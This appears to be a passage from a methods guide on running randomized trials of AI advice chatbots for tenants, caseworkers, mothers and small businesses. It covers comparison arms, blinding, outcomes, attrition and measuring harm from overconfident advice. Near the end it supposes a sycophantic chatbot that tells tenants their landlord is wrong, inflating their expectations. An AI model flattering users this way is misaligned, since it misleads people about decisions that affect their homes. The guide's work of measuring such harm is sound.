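Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment of this kind with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about imaginary clients. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were right.

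| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Their average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The suggestions raised scores by an average of 21 percentage points, which Chen, Esposito and colleagues report as an improvement of about 40% in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*. But more than half of the caseworkers who received suggestions got nearly perfect ones. The project's real chatbot, built by Nava, correctly answered 76% to 82% of the questions in a typical set. Its effect would therefore probably fall between the 8-point gain from the worst suggestions and the 24-point gain from the middling ones.

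The caseworkers were little better than laypeople at telling good advice from bad. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. On the questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, 38% answered correctly without a suggestion, 73% with a right one and about 19% with a wrong one. Putting a professional between the chatbot and the layperson is therefore only a partial safeguard.

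The comparison arm was probably weaker than ordinary practice, because Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other outside tools, and caseworkers would normally look up a puzzling question. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), 66 law students checked whether default judgments met the legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant. That comparison arm was probably too strong, because the students had more time and resources than real court staff. Those with the AI were still 6% more accurate on the average requirement. If staff use the AI as much as the participants did, the gain would probably be bigger in a busy courthouse, and smaller in a Los Angeles charity, than these experiments found.

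Nava's chatbot also had a nonrandomized 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organizations. About 65% of those with access used it, and Chen and colleagues report an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. Even a large improvement in the answers to one question a week may not change much for clients. To find out, researchers would have to follow the clients. They would also have to randomize caseworkers instead of clients, because a caseworker who learns a rule from the chatbot for one client will remember it for the next. As with randomizing whole courthouses, this increases the number of people needed.

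How much helpers use an AI can depend on their training. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes a trial with 1,559 judges in three arms. One arm got an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it. Another got JudgeGPT and a general seminar on technology and law, and the third got only the seminar. Judges who got the lectures used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who got it with the seminar. Districts with more of the lecture-trained judges resolved more cases, while access without the lectures had little effect.

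The researchers might have concluded that the AI was useless if they had left out the lectures, or given it all the credit if they had left out the arm with JudgeGPT and the seminar. They still can't say what the lectures would have done alone, because no arm got the lectures without JudgeGPT. Judges in such an arm could have applied what they learned to ordinary ChatGPT.

### Blinding

Drug trials use a dummy pill so that patients don't know which arm they are in. This is called blinding, and it is rarely possible with a chatbot, because tenants know whether they are talking to one. Tenants who hear that others got an AI assistant may open ChatGPT to compensate, or may feel cheated and give up. Those who got the assistant may describe their results more favorably to the people who provided it.

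Researchers can limit these effects by saying little about what the other arms get. Gorodnichenko and Heil registered their inflation trial under a title that doesn't mention AI, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026), and kept the detailed plan private until the study ended. They had filed the plan in advance, so they couldn't change it without anyone noticing.

Blinding is easier when both arms get a chatbot. Holz and colleagues gave some households a human-like chatbot called Marina and others a more mechanical one called TaxBot. A homeowner who saw only Marina had no reason to suspect that TaxBot existed.

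The people who judge the results can often be blinded even when participants can't. Lawyers who grade tenants' forms shouldn't know which arm each form came from, although they may recognize a chatbot's style. Official records are even safer from bias, because a court clerk who enters a default has no stake in the study and usually doesn't know about it.

### Which comparison to choose

The most useful comparison is with what the institution would do without the AI. For the eviction assistant, that is probably a good leaflet with the same legal content and reminders, sent on the same day. If a third arm is feasible, the court should leave some tenants with only their usual help, to test whether either the leaflet or the assistant does any good.

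| Comparison arm | Question the trial answers | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contact | Does the whole package, including any letter or reminder, change anything? | A reminder alone could explain the result, and some people will use their own chatbot |
| Usual help | Does adding the AI improve on what people get now? | Usual help differs from place to place and increasingly includes AI |
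| Good leaflet or web search | Does a conversation add anything to written information? | The difference may be small, so the trial needs many people |
| Human adviser | Could the AI take the adviser's place? | Expensive, and the two will look equal if neither helps |
| Helper without AI, against helper with AI | Does giving the AI to helpers benefit their clients? | Researchers must randomize helpers, and learn nothing about people who use AI alone |
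| Chatbot conversation without advice | Does the advice matter, apart from the time and attention? | Nobody would offer this in practice, and people may ask for advice anyway |

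## Choosing and measuring outcomes

A chatbot may beat a leaflet on one outcome and do no better on another. In the eviction trial, researchers could choose from these outcomes, which run from the tenant's first contact with the assistant to her life months later:

| Outcome | Possible measure | When it is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Whether she asked the assistant a question | Same day |
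| Understanding | Whether she can say what she must file, and by when | Within days |
| Action | Whether she filed an answer to the landlord's claims | Within weeks |
| Official decision | Whether the court ordered her eviction | Weeks to months |
| Home and money | Whether she still lives there, and how much she owes | About six months |
| Health and hardship | Stress, skipped meals, nights without a home | A year or more |

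Even "use" needs a careful definition. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a text-message service for 290 patients who had given birth at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. Of these patients, 98.6% interacted with the service at least once, but only 52% asked it a question.

### Near outcomes and far ones

Results near the top of the table arrive quickly, and detecting an effect on them takes fewer people. Results near the bottom are the ones people care about, but they depend on many things besides the advice. The eviction trial needed 795 people per arm to detect a 6.75-percentage-point fall in defaults. Suppose one in three tenants whom the offer saves from default keeps a home she would otherwise have lost. The share who keep their homes then rises by only 2.25 points, say from 40% to 42.25%, and detecting that takes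 about 7,500 people per arm.

Researchers who can't afford to measure the outcome that matters often settle for a surrogate, an easily measured result used in its place. They usually defend the choice by pointing out that the two are correlated. For example, Public Citizen's *Raba and Jimenez's important study on what happens when debt defendants have* describes an analysis of 2.2 million court records from California debt cases, in which defendants who took part did better than those who didn't. But those who took part may have had better defenses to begin with, so getting more people to take part might not help them as much as the correlation suggests.

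Von Geldern (2026), in *From Policy to Practice*, studied both a correlation and the effect of an intervention in Pierce County, Washington. In 8,234 eviction cases, attending a preliminary hearing strongly predicted getting a lawyer and a better result. A randomized trial covering 712 hearings then tested a postcard that reached tenants a few days beforehand, told them about free legal help, and urged them to attend. The postcard raised attendance from 52.0% to 60.3%.

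| What happened | Odds with the postcard, relative to odds without | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant attended the hearing | 1.38 | 1.02 to 1.87 |
| Court screened her for a free lawyer | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.86 |
| Court appointed a lawyer | 1.29 | 0.94 to 1.75 |
| Court ordered eviction | 0.85 | 0.62 to 1.15 |
| Tenant had to leave under an order or agreement | 0.89 | 0.65 to 1.21 |

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and in the last two rows a ratio below 1 is good for the tenant. The estimated effects are weaker for outcomes further removed from the postcard, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could have produced this pattern. The trial also can't rule out a useful reduction in evictions. If 40% of tenants without a postcard had an eviction order, the interval in the fourth row would run from about 11 percentage points below that rate to 3.5 points above it.

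One far outcome did reach statistical significance. When courts ordered tenants to pay money, the amounts were 16.7% lower in the postcard group. But this comparison covers only the 235 cases that ended in such an order, and the postcard may have affected which cases those were. It would be safer to compare all cases and enter zero for tenants who were ordered to pay nothing.

### A chatbot for new and expectant mothers

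Researchers can also choose an outcome so indirectly connected to the help that a null result is hard to interpret. Norell and colleagues tested Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infant health, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open*. According to Gallagher, they enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups in the US who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half got Rosie, and the other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month.

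After a year, the two groups' anxiety and depression scores were almost the same. The chatbot group scored 0.23 points lower on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, with a 95% interval from 1.05 points lower to 0.59 higher. It scored 0.10 points higher on a similar anxiety scale, with an interval from 0.77 lower to 0.96 higher. Norell and colleagues also found no detectable difference in emergency visits, postpartum checkups, contraception or sleep.

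The trial makes a large average benefit for mental health unlikely, but most participants had little room to improve. At the start, the median scores were 3 for depression and 2 for anxiety. If one participant in ten had serious depression and Rosie lowered those people's scores by five points, the average would fall by only half a point, which is well inside the interval. Moderate to severe depression could have been anywhere from 30% less common to more than twice as common in the chatbot group, so that result is inconclusive too.

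A good answer about a baby's milestones would also affect a mother's depression only indirectly. In the trial's registry record, which Syfrah (2023) reproduces, the primary outcomes are depression, emergency visits and attendance at well-baby visits. A chatbot about infant health could plausibly affect attendance more directly. Gallagher gives the primary outcomes as anxiety and depression, and lists emergency visits as secondary. Changing the primary outcome can let researchers pick whichever result looks best. The change doesn't seem to have benefited anyone here, since both of the new primary outcomes were null, but readers should still get the result for every outcome in the original plan.

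In the chatbot group, 98.4% of participants asked at least one question, so lack of use doesn't explain the null result. But they earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so they may have asked without wanting the answers.

Gallagher contrasts this with a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness, among 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.93 points with Therabot and by 4.22 points among people on a waiting list. These participants had much more room to improve, but the trials also differed in the chatbot, the comparison arm and the length of follow-up, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Because scores also fell on the waiting list, more than half of the improvement among Therabot users might have happened anyway, so researchers shouldn't judge a chatbot just by comparing its users' scores before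 and after.

### The Los Angeles eviction trial

A large trial can cover both near and far outcomes. Bernal and Caspi (2026), in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, registered one with 20,000 eviction cases in Los Angeles Superior Court. It tests redesigned court notices, text-message reminders, free remote access to court documents and a link to an online tool for filing an answer, none of which is AI advice. According to Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*, the team plans to evaluate AI tools later, including one that refers people to legal help and another that helps court staff find errors in default judgments.

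The last digit of the case number determines which notice a tenant gets and whether she gets text reminders. Each of the ten combinations has about 2,000 cases, but Bernal and Caspi will mostly pool them. For the texts, they can compare about 10,000 cases with reminders and 10,000 without. About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice. The trial has 80% power to detect a rise of 1.9 percentage points from the texts, or 3.1 points from each change to the notice.

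They named five primary outcomes, all of which they can take from court data.

| Primary outcome | What counts | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer filed | Any defendant in the case filed one | Whether it raised a good defense |
| Default judgment | The court recorded one | What happened to tenants who avoided default |
| Dismissal | The court recorded one | Whether the tenant won, paid or had already left |
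| Representation | Any defendant had a lawyer on record at any point | How much the lawyer did |
| Writ of possession | The court issued an order that lets officers remove the tenant | Whether tenants without a writ left anyway |

The answer rate alone would be a poor measure of who loses a home. In 2023, more than half of the county's tenants facing eviction filed no answer, but only about a third of cases ended in default, which means many cases without an answer must have ended some other way. The writ rate is much closer to what tenants care about, but the texts will probably affect it less. If they raised the answer rate by 1.9 percentage points and a quarter of the extra answers prevented a writ, the writ rate would fall by about half a point. Even 20,000 cases are too few to detect that reliably.

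Having five primary outcomes instead of one also makes it more likely that at least one will show an effect by chance, so the results would be most convincing if answers rose and both defaults and writs fell.

Bernal and Caspi also hope to link the cases to credit scores and phone-location data. These would show how soon a tenant moved, how long she stayed at the next place and when she settled somewhere stable. Few trials of legal help measure outcomes this close to what tenants care about. But a tenant who lost her phone service along with her home would disappear from the location data when her outcome matters most.

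### Records, surveys and expert grading

Official records are usually the best source for what a court or agency decided. They cover every participant, including those who don't respond to surveys. But they omit what happens outside the institution, such as informal evictions, in which a landlord who has no court order changes the locks or pressures a tenant to leave.

Caspi and Rafkin (2024), in *Legal Assistance for Evictions*, randomly offered lawyers to 307 tenants with court cases in Memphis, Tennessee, and compared them with 833 others. They also surveyed tenants, and about 66% of respondents had eventually been evicted. Informal evictions made up 24 of those 66 percentage points, so court records alone would have missed more than a third of the evictions. If legal help led landlords to avoid court and change the locks instead, the program would look successful in court records even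 though the tenants had still been evicted. The survey showed no sign of this, but it reached too few people to rule it out.

A settlement can also be a loss that the official result doesn't show. In Pierce County, von Geldern counted tenants as displaced if the court ordered eviction or if the case file contained an agreement or order to move out, which required reading hearing minutes and settlements as well as the official result. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read the agreements as a check, and von Geldern reviewed any case where the two readings conflicted. Researchers who use an LLM this way should apply the same procedure to both arms, so that its mistakes are less likely to favor one of them.

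Surveys are the only practical source for stress, hunger and much else, but advice can change how people answer. Among participants in the Rosie trial who were pregnant when they joined, the chatbot group reported pregnancy complications at a 40% higher rate (95% interval 2% to 92%). Norell and colleagues suggest that Rosie may have made people more aware of their symptoms, though the difference could also be due to chance. Medical records could help researchers tell whether complications increased or people just reported more of them, but records would miss symptoms that nobody took to a doctor.

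Researchers need lawyers to grade tenants' answers to the court without knowing which arm of the study each tenant was in, because neither court data nor surveys show how good the answers were. A research assistant should first remove names and put every answer into the same layout. Two lawyers should then grade each answer separately, and they can work from a checklist of items such as whether the tenant pointed out that the landlord gave too little notice. Researchers can also ask the graders to guess the arm. If they guess right much more than half the time, the writing style may be revealing it, and researchers should trust the factual items on the checklist more than the graders' overall impressions.

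A tenant who filed nothing should get the lowest grade rather than be excluded from the analysis. Otherwise, an assistant that persuades less confident tenants to file could lower the average grade without making anyone's answer worse.

### People who can't be reached

Caspi and Rafkin got responses from only 39% of the tenants they contacted, and the response rate differed between the arms and between tenants with and without an eviction judgment. Such differences can mislead. If a chatbot had no effect on who keeps a home but kept some evicted tenants in touch with the project, more of them would answer the survey, and the chatbot would wrongly appear to increase evictions.

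| | Chatbot arm | Comparison arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants still in their homes | 600 | 600 |
| Replies from tenants still in their homes | 420 | 420 |
| Replies from tenants who lost their homes | 220 | 140 |
| Share of replies from tenants still in their homes | 66% | 75% |

The survey makes a chatbot with no effect look harmful by nine percentage points. If evicted tenants had been equally hard to reach in both arms, both shares would have been too high, but the difference between them would have been zero.

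Researchers can work out how bad the problem could be by filling in the missing answers in the most extreme ways. If everyone who didn't reply in the chatbot arm kept their homes and everyone who didn't reply in the comparison arm lost theirs, the chatbot's effect would be +36 points. In the opposite case, it would be −44 points. The width of this range, 80 points, is the sum of the two arms' missing shares, so if 5% were missing from each arm, the range would be 10 points wide.

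Another check is to compare outcomes that appear in both the survey and the official records. In Memphis, the survey and court data gave almost identical estimates wherever Caspi and Rafkin could compare them. This is reassuring about the survey's accuracy on court judgments, but less so on informal evictions, which no official record could confirm.

It is better to lose fewer people in the first place. Researchers can collect several contact details at enrollment, and should pay everyone the same amount for answering and make the same number of calls to each arm. If many people still don't reply, researchers can pick a random sample of them and spend most of the remaining budget on finding the people in it. In the comparison arm above, 440 tenants didn't reply. If the researchers chose 110 of them at random and found nearly all, each tenant they found would represent about four of the 440.

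### How long to follow people

In the Memphis trial, having a lawyer reduced eviction judgments within 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61.0%. But for roughly the first half of the trial, the lawyers could help tenants apply to an emergency program that paid overdue rent. After the program closed, having a lawyer still reduced judgments in the first 30 days, but by 180 days the estimated reduction was 8 points, with a 95% interval from a 21.5-point reduction to a 5.5-point increase.

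Researchers who stopped after 30 days would have reported that lawyers prevented evictions even without the rent program, although the lawyers may mostly have delayed them. Researchers can count both prevention and delay by measuring how many nights each tenant spends in her home during the first 180 days. A tenant who leaves two months later than she otherwise would have gains about 60 nights, and one who stays gains more.

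Evaluators should follow everyone for the same number of days after assignment, because measuring outcomes when each case closes would give more time to the arm with slower cases. Follow-up should also be long enough for most cases in the comparison arm to finish. Bernal and Caspi plan to stop sending the new notices in September 2026 but continue the study until the end of 2027, which leaves at least 15 months for the last cases.

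Trials of mental health chatbots usually end much sooner. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a survey of earlier reviews, includes one review of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. The trials ran between 2 and 16 weeks, and only two had a follow-up at three months. On average, the 18 trials found small improvements in depression and anxiety, but such short trials can't show whether the improvements last a year.

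### Fees, time and delay

Acting on advice can cost money, so an evaluation should measure what people spend as well as whether they win. California charges debt defendants at least $225 to file an answer, according to Public Citizen. Suppose a chatbot persuades 100 defendants to file who otherwise wouldn't have, and none gets the fee waived. Together they pay at least $22,500. If 12 of them avoid judgments averaging $1,500, they save $18,000, so the group is at least $4,500 worse off even though more of its members won. Greiner and Matthews roughly doubled participation among debt defendants in Boston with their mailings, and a result like that should be reported with what the defendants spent and saved by participating.

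Researchers should record every participant's fees, lost wages and hours spent on the problem, in both arms. They can add up the money, but it is better to report the hours separately, because a day in court is less of a burden for a retired tenant than for one who could lose her job for missing a shift. They should also decide beforehand whom delay helps, since the legal-aid trials suggest that it can hurt someone waiting for unemployment benefits but help a tenant.

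### When the goal is unclear or changes

Researchers who count evictions assume that every tenant wants to stay, but some would rather have two months to move out and no eviction on their record. In a trial of advice about whether to leave a job or a partner, there may be no result that everyone would call a success.

Caspi and Rafkin asked tenants to choose between a lawyer and various amounts of cash, with a chance of getting what they chose. On average, tenants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer. Yet Caspi and Rafkin estimate that after the rent program ended, the lawyer's effect on tenants' later wages, through preventing evictions, was worth only about $75. When asked why they valued a lawyer, 63% of tenants mentioned less stress and 56% help with negotiating out of court, but only 39% mentioned fighting the eviction in court. A trial that counts only judgments could miss much of what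 these tenants wanted. But they chose before getting any help, so the $691 measures what they expected from a lawyer rather than what they received.

Good advice may change what a person wants, so researchers can misjudge it if they ask for her goal at the start and then check whether she achieved it. For example, a tenant who wants to stay may learn from the chatbot that she has no defense, and negotiate an extra month and a smaller debt instead. The advice would count as a failure under her original goal. Judging everyone by their latest goal is no better, because a chatbot could then score well by persuading people to expect less.

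Advice can also lead people to contest a case. Bernal and Yuan sent some tenants in an Arizona court a link to a website with possible defenses, arguments to use in court and a tool that filled in answers. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), the materials had no detectable overall effect on attendance or case results, but Hispanic tenants who received them were more likely to get an eviction order. Bernal and Yuan suggest that these tenants might otherwise have paid or settled, and that their resistance provoked some landlords to seek the harshest outcome. This explanation is plausible, but subgroup results often arise by chance. To test it, researchers would have to ask tenants in both arms, before and after the advice, whether they meant to fight, pay or leave.

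In a trial of legal or financial advice, it is probably best to judge everyone by the same few concrete results, such as nights at home and money owed, and to report changes in people's goals separately. For personal advice, researchers may have to rely more on what people say they want, and should ask them again months later, after they have lived with the decision.

### Reading the pattern of results

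Two trials can find the same lack of benefit for different reasons. Ranjit, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining Impacts of an AI-based Nutrition Education Chatbot* that few of the pregnant Texans in their study took up the chatbot, and that it had minimal effect on their fruit and vegetable intake. In the Rosie trial, almost everyone offered the chatbot used it, so increasing uptake would not have solved the problem. Researchers can tell such cases apart by measuring several steps, including uptake.

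| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few people use the help, and nothing else changes | The trial says little about the advice itself | Why people ignored the offer |
| Most people use it, and nothing else changes | It told them little they could act on, or the outcome had little room to improve | Conversations, and scores at the start |
| More tenants know the deadline, but no more file | Something other than ignorance stops them | Fees, fear of court, trouble with the form |
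| More answers filed, but no fewer evictions | The extra answers didn't change the result, or the trial was too small to detect a diluted effect | Lawyers' grades, and the interval for evictions |
| Fewer evictions at 30 days, but not at 180 | The help mainly caused delay | Nights at home, and rent that built up meanwhile |
| Fewer court evictions, but as many tenants move out | More tenants leave through settlements or informal evictions | Settlement terms and survey answers |
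| No more answers filed, but fewer evictions | Tenants paid or settled without answering, or the result is due to chance | Payments, settlements and a second trial |
| Better results in court, but as much hardship later | The court case wasn't the main problem, or the costs used up the gain | Income, debts and fees |

In each row, "no fewer" or "no more" means only that the researchers detected no difference. The fourth pattern is the easiest to misread, because the same advice could produce that pattern in a trial of 700 cases but show fewer evictions in a trial of 15,000.

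## Measuring the harm done by overconfident advice

A null result can also hide harm. If a chatbot helps some tenants keep their homes but leads others to lose theirs, the two effects may cancel out in the average. Wrong advice is most dangerous when it sounds certain, because the tenant has little reason to check it.

### Overconfidence and overreliance

Overconfidence is certainty that exceeds accuracy. If a chatbot says it is 95% certain of its answers but only 80% of them are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Most chatbots don't state their certainty as a number, so researchers can ask raters how certain the wording sounds, without telling them which answers are right.

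Users can be overconfident too. Researchers can ask every tenant in both arms when their answer to the court is due and how sure they are of the date. Suppose tenants in the chatbot arm are 85% sure on average and 70% are right, while those in the comparison arm are 60% sure on average and 60% are right. The chatbot has raised accuracy by 10 points but confidence by 25, leaving tenants in its arm overconfident by 15 points on average. Some tenants with the wrong date might have phoned the clerk if they had felt less sure.

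This certainty does harm when people act on it. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and researchers can measure it by sorting users into a two-by-two table. Here are 1,000 invented tenants:

| | Follows the advice | Doesn't follow it | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Advice is wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The overreliance rate is 70 / 100, or 70%. This is the most important rate to report because it measures how often people fail to catch a mistake. The underreliance rate, the share of right advice that people ignore, is 180 / 900, or 20%. These tenants follow 80% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice, so they can barely tell the two apart.

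Researchers should also report the share of all users who follow wrong advice, which is 7% here. Suppose a better model gives wrong advice to only 40 tenants, but 36 of them follow it because they have learned to trust the chatbot. Overreliance rises to 90%, yet the number of misled tenants falls from 70 to 36.

Some of the 70 tenants would have made the same mistake without a chatbot, so none of these rates measures harm directly. Researchers still need the comparison arm to find out how much worse off the advice left people.

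### When most users gain but the average user loses

Suppose a chatbot's advice about debts gains 90% of users $200 each and costs the other 10% $2,500 each. The average effect is:

*0.9 × $200 − 0.1 × $2,500 = −$70*

Nine users in ten are better off and could honestly recommend the chatbot, but the users as a group lose money.

A trial could easily miss this. Suppose that without the chatbot, people's financial results would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1,000, and that the gains and losses are unrelated to where people are on that curve.

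| Measure | Chatbot arm against comparison arm | People needed per arm to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average result | $70 lower | About 4,250 |
| Median result | About $60 higher | Points the wrong way |
| Share finishing more than $2,000 below the comparison arm's average | 8% against 2% | About 220 |

The median, the result of the person in the middle, makes the chatbot look helpful because it is barely affected by how much the unlucky users lose. Dropping extreme results as outliers would have a similar effect. The average gives the right answer but needs a huge trial. Counting severe losses reveals the problem with about a twentieth as many people, but it doesn't measure the gains. It is therefore best to judge overall benefit by the average and to count severe losses as a separate safety outcome, with the threshold for a severe loss fixed in advance.

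This count does not measure how many people the chatbot harmed, because some people in the comparison arm also lose more than $2,000, and nobody can see how a particular chatbot user would have done without it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that even a randomized trial can usually establish only a range for the share of people a treatment harms. Suppose 60% of the comparison arm and 65% of the chatbot arm avoid default. The share harmed could be anywhere from zero to 35%. At the low end, the chatbot harmed nobody and helped 5%. At the high end, all of the 35% who defaulted with the chatbot would have avoided default without it, while the chatbot helped another 40% avoid default.

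Facts recorded before assignment can narrow this range. Suppose the chatbot raises the share avoiding default from 60% to 80% among the half of tenants who speak English at home, but lowers it from 60% to 50% among the other half. It must then have harmed at least 10% of the second half, or 5% of all tenants. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that dividing people into the right two groups is enough to get the best possible lower limit. Researchers should choose the groups beforehand.

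Harm counts also help researchers decide when to stop a trial early. With 200 people in each arm of the debt trial, they would expect about five severe losses in the comparison arm and 16 in the chatbot arm. The interval for the average effect would still extend about $225 either side of the estimate, so a rule based on the average would almost never stop the trial at that point.

The plan should say how often someone will check the data for harm. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, a chatbot that has no effect has about a 14% chance of triggering a false alarm. Requiring a p-value below 0.01 at each check keeps that chance under 5%. Stopping early for benefit should require stronger evidence than stopping for harm, because gains such as filed answers may appear well before harms such as lost homes. For the same reason, the stopping rule should include a harm that shows up quickly,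 such as a missed deadline.

### The Kenyan business adviser

In an earlier trial, some participants gained and others lost, although the average effect was unremarkable. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms and fast-food stalls. In 2023, they gave a randomly chosen half an adviser built on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp. The others got written business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

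The 2024 version estimated the average effect on an index of revenue and profit at 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Otis and colleagues had also planned to compare owners whose businesses were performing above or below the median before the trial. The latest version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, published in *Management Science*, reports that the AI made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse (the 2024 version estimated about 8%), while the stronger ones may have gained more than 15%.

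The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. The p-values in the appendix, corrected for testing several effects, are 0.02 for the loss among weaker businesses and 0.09 for the gain among stronger ones. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), a summary for managers, presents the 15% gain without mentioning that the evidence for it is weaker.

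Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, but seem to have acted on different parts of it. Among owners of weaker businesses in the comparison arm, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes they had made. The share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with the AI. Owners of stronger businesses made more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. Discounts are a plausible cause of the losses, since a shop that cuts prices without attracting more customers earns less. But the researchers found this pattern through an exploratory analysis of the owners' own descriptions, and they didn't randomly assign anyone to offer discounts.

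Otis and colleagues warned the owners that the AI might give incorrect or unhelpful advice, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt. The warning didn't prevent the losses. It may have reduced them, but we can't tell because no group used the adviser without it.

### Willingness to trust and act

Many people say they trust chatbots on subjects where a mistake could be harmful. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*. The table gives the share who trusted the accuracy of LLM information at least "somewhat".

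| Topic | At least somewhat | Very much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On legal and health matters, people still trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more than LLMs. The odds that a respondent trusted LLMs were roughly three to five times higher among people who used them at least weekly, depending on the topic. Using LLMs may build trust in them, or people who already trust them may use them more. The national figures are probably somewhat lower, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific and 93% of their respondents had used an LLM.

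These figures don't show overconfidence. Trusting a source "somewhat" is sensible if it is usually right, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still check its answer before acting.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring reliance. UK adults read answers to 18 legal questions, written by either ChatGPT or a lawyer, and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each answer. Fifty people who didn't know who had written the answers gave ChatGPT an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the averages were 7.08 for ChatGPT and 6.82 for the lawyers. Another 50 people, who were told the source, gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, a difference that chance could easily explain.

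In a third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or an AI had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So people who don't know the source can't reliably protect themselves by spotting AI text.

ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The researchers didn't check whether the advice was correct, so the experiments measure willingness to act, not overreliance. The difference can matter, as with a question from a homeowner whose council had rejected a metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color, unless special protections apply to the property.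 If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who confidently followed ChatGPT might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

### Potential harm and observed harm

To find out how often advice is dangerously wrong, researchers need experts to grade it. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) based 100 cases on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm each would do. An LLM then compared the AI systems' recommendations with those ratings.

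Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a crucial test. In *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, all six models tested also had higher average scores for harmful omissions than for harmful recommendations. Anyone filling in the two-by-two table should therefore count advice as wrong if it leaves out an essential step. For example, a tenant who receives an excellent explanation of her defense but isn't told the deadline can still lose by default because she misses it.

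The NOHARM figures are rates of potential harm, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of real clinical events. A patient is harmed only if she follows the bad advice and no doctor, pharmacist or stroke of luck prevents the harm. Suppose 10% of answers contain a potentially severe error, half of the users follow it, and nothing prevents the harm in a fifth of those cases. Then 1% of users suffer severe harm (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20). The grading was also strict, and often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it.

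Laypeople could also fare worse than the benchmark suggests. Doctors wrote the original questions, and the researchers added details where a case was unclear. But the Oxford study found that laypeople often leave out facts the model needs.

Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the NOHARM cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems, so refusing to give advice can be dangerous. But a layperson's alternative to a chatbot is often to call a doctor. If a reassuring answer stops her from calling, the fair comparison is with what the doctor would have done.

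### Finding harm in a field trial

Researchers are unlikely to find harms like this unless they decide beforehand where to look. In the eviction trial, they could record the following in both arms:

| Possible harm | What to record |
| --- | --- |
| Inflated expectations | The tenant's estimate of her chance of keeping the home, and whether she keeps it |
| Refused settlement | Each offer, her reply, and how the final result compares |
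| Missed deadline | The real date, the date she believed, and when she filed |
| Help not sought | Whether and when she contacted a lawyer, legal-aid office or court clerk |

Suppose tenants in the chatbot arm put their chance of keeping the home at 75% on average, and 45% keep it. In the comparison arm, the average estimate is 55%, and 40% keep their homes. More tenants in the chatbot arm keep their homes, but the gap between their average estimate and the actual rate is twice as large, at 30 points instead of 15. A sycophantic chatbot could easily cause the larger gap by agreeing with each tenant that her landlord is in the wrong.

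Overconfident advice can cost people money by leading them to refuse a good settlement. For example, a landlord might offer a tenant $1,500 to leave within 60 days. The chatbot says her defense is strong, so she refuses, then loses in court and gets nothing. Her loss doesn't prove that the advice was bad, because a 50% chance of a result worth $4,000 is worth $2,000 on average, which is more than the offer. Researchers should therefore compare both the average result in each arm and the share of everyone in the arm who ended up worse off than if they had accepted an offer they refused. If that share is higher in the chatbot arm and the average result is no better, the advice probably made people too reluctant to settle.

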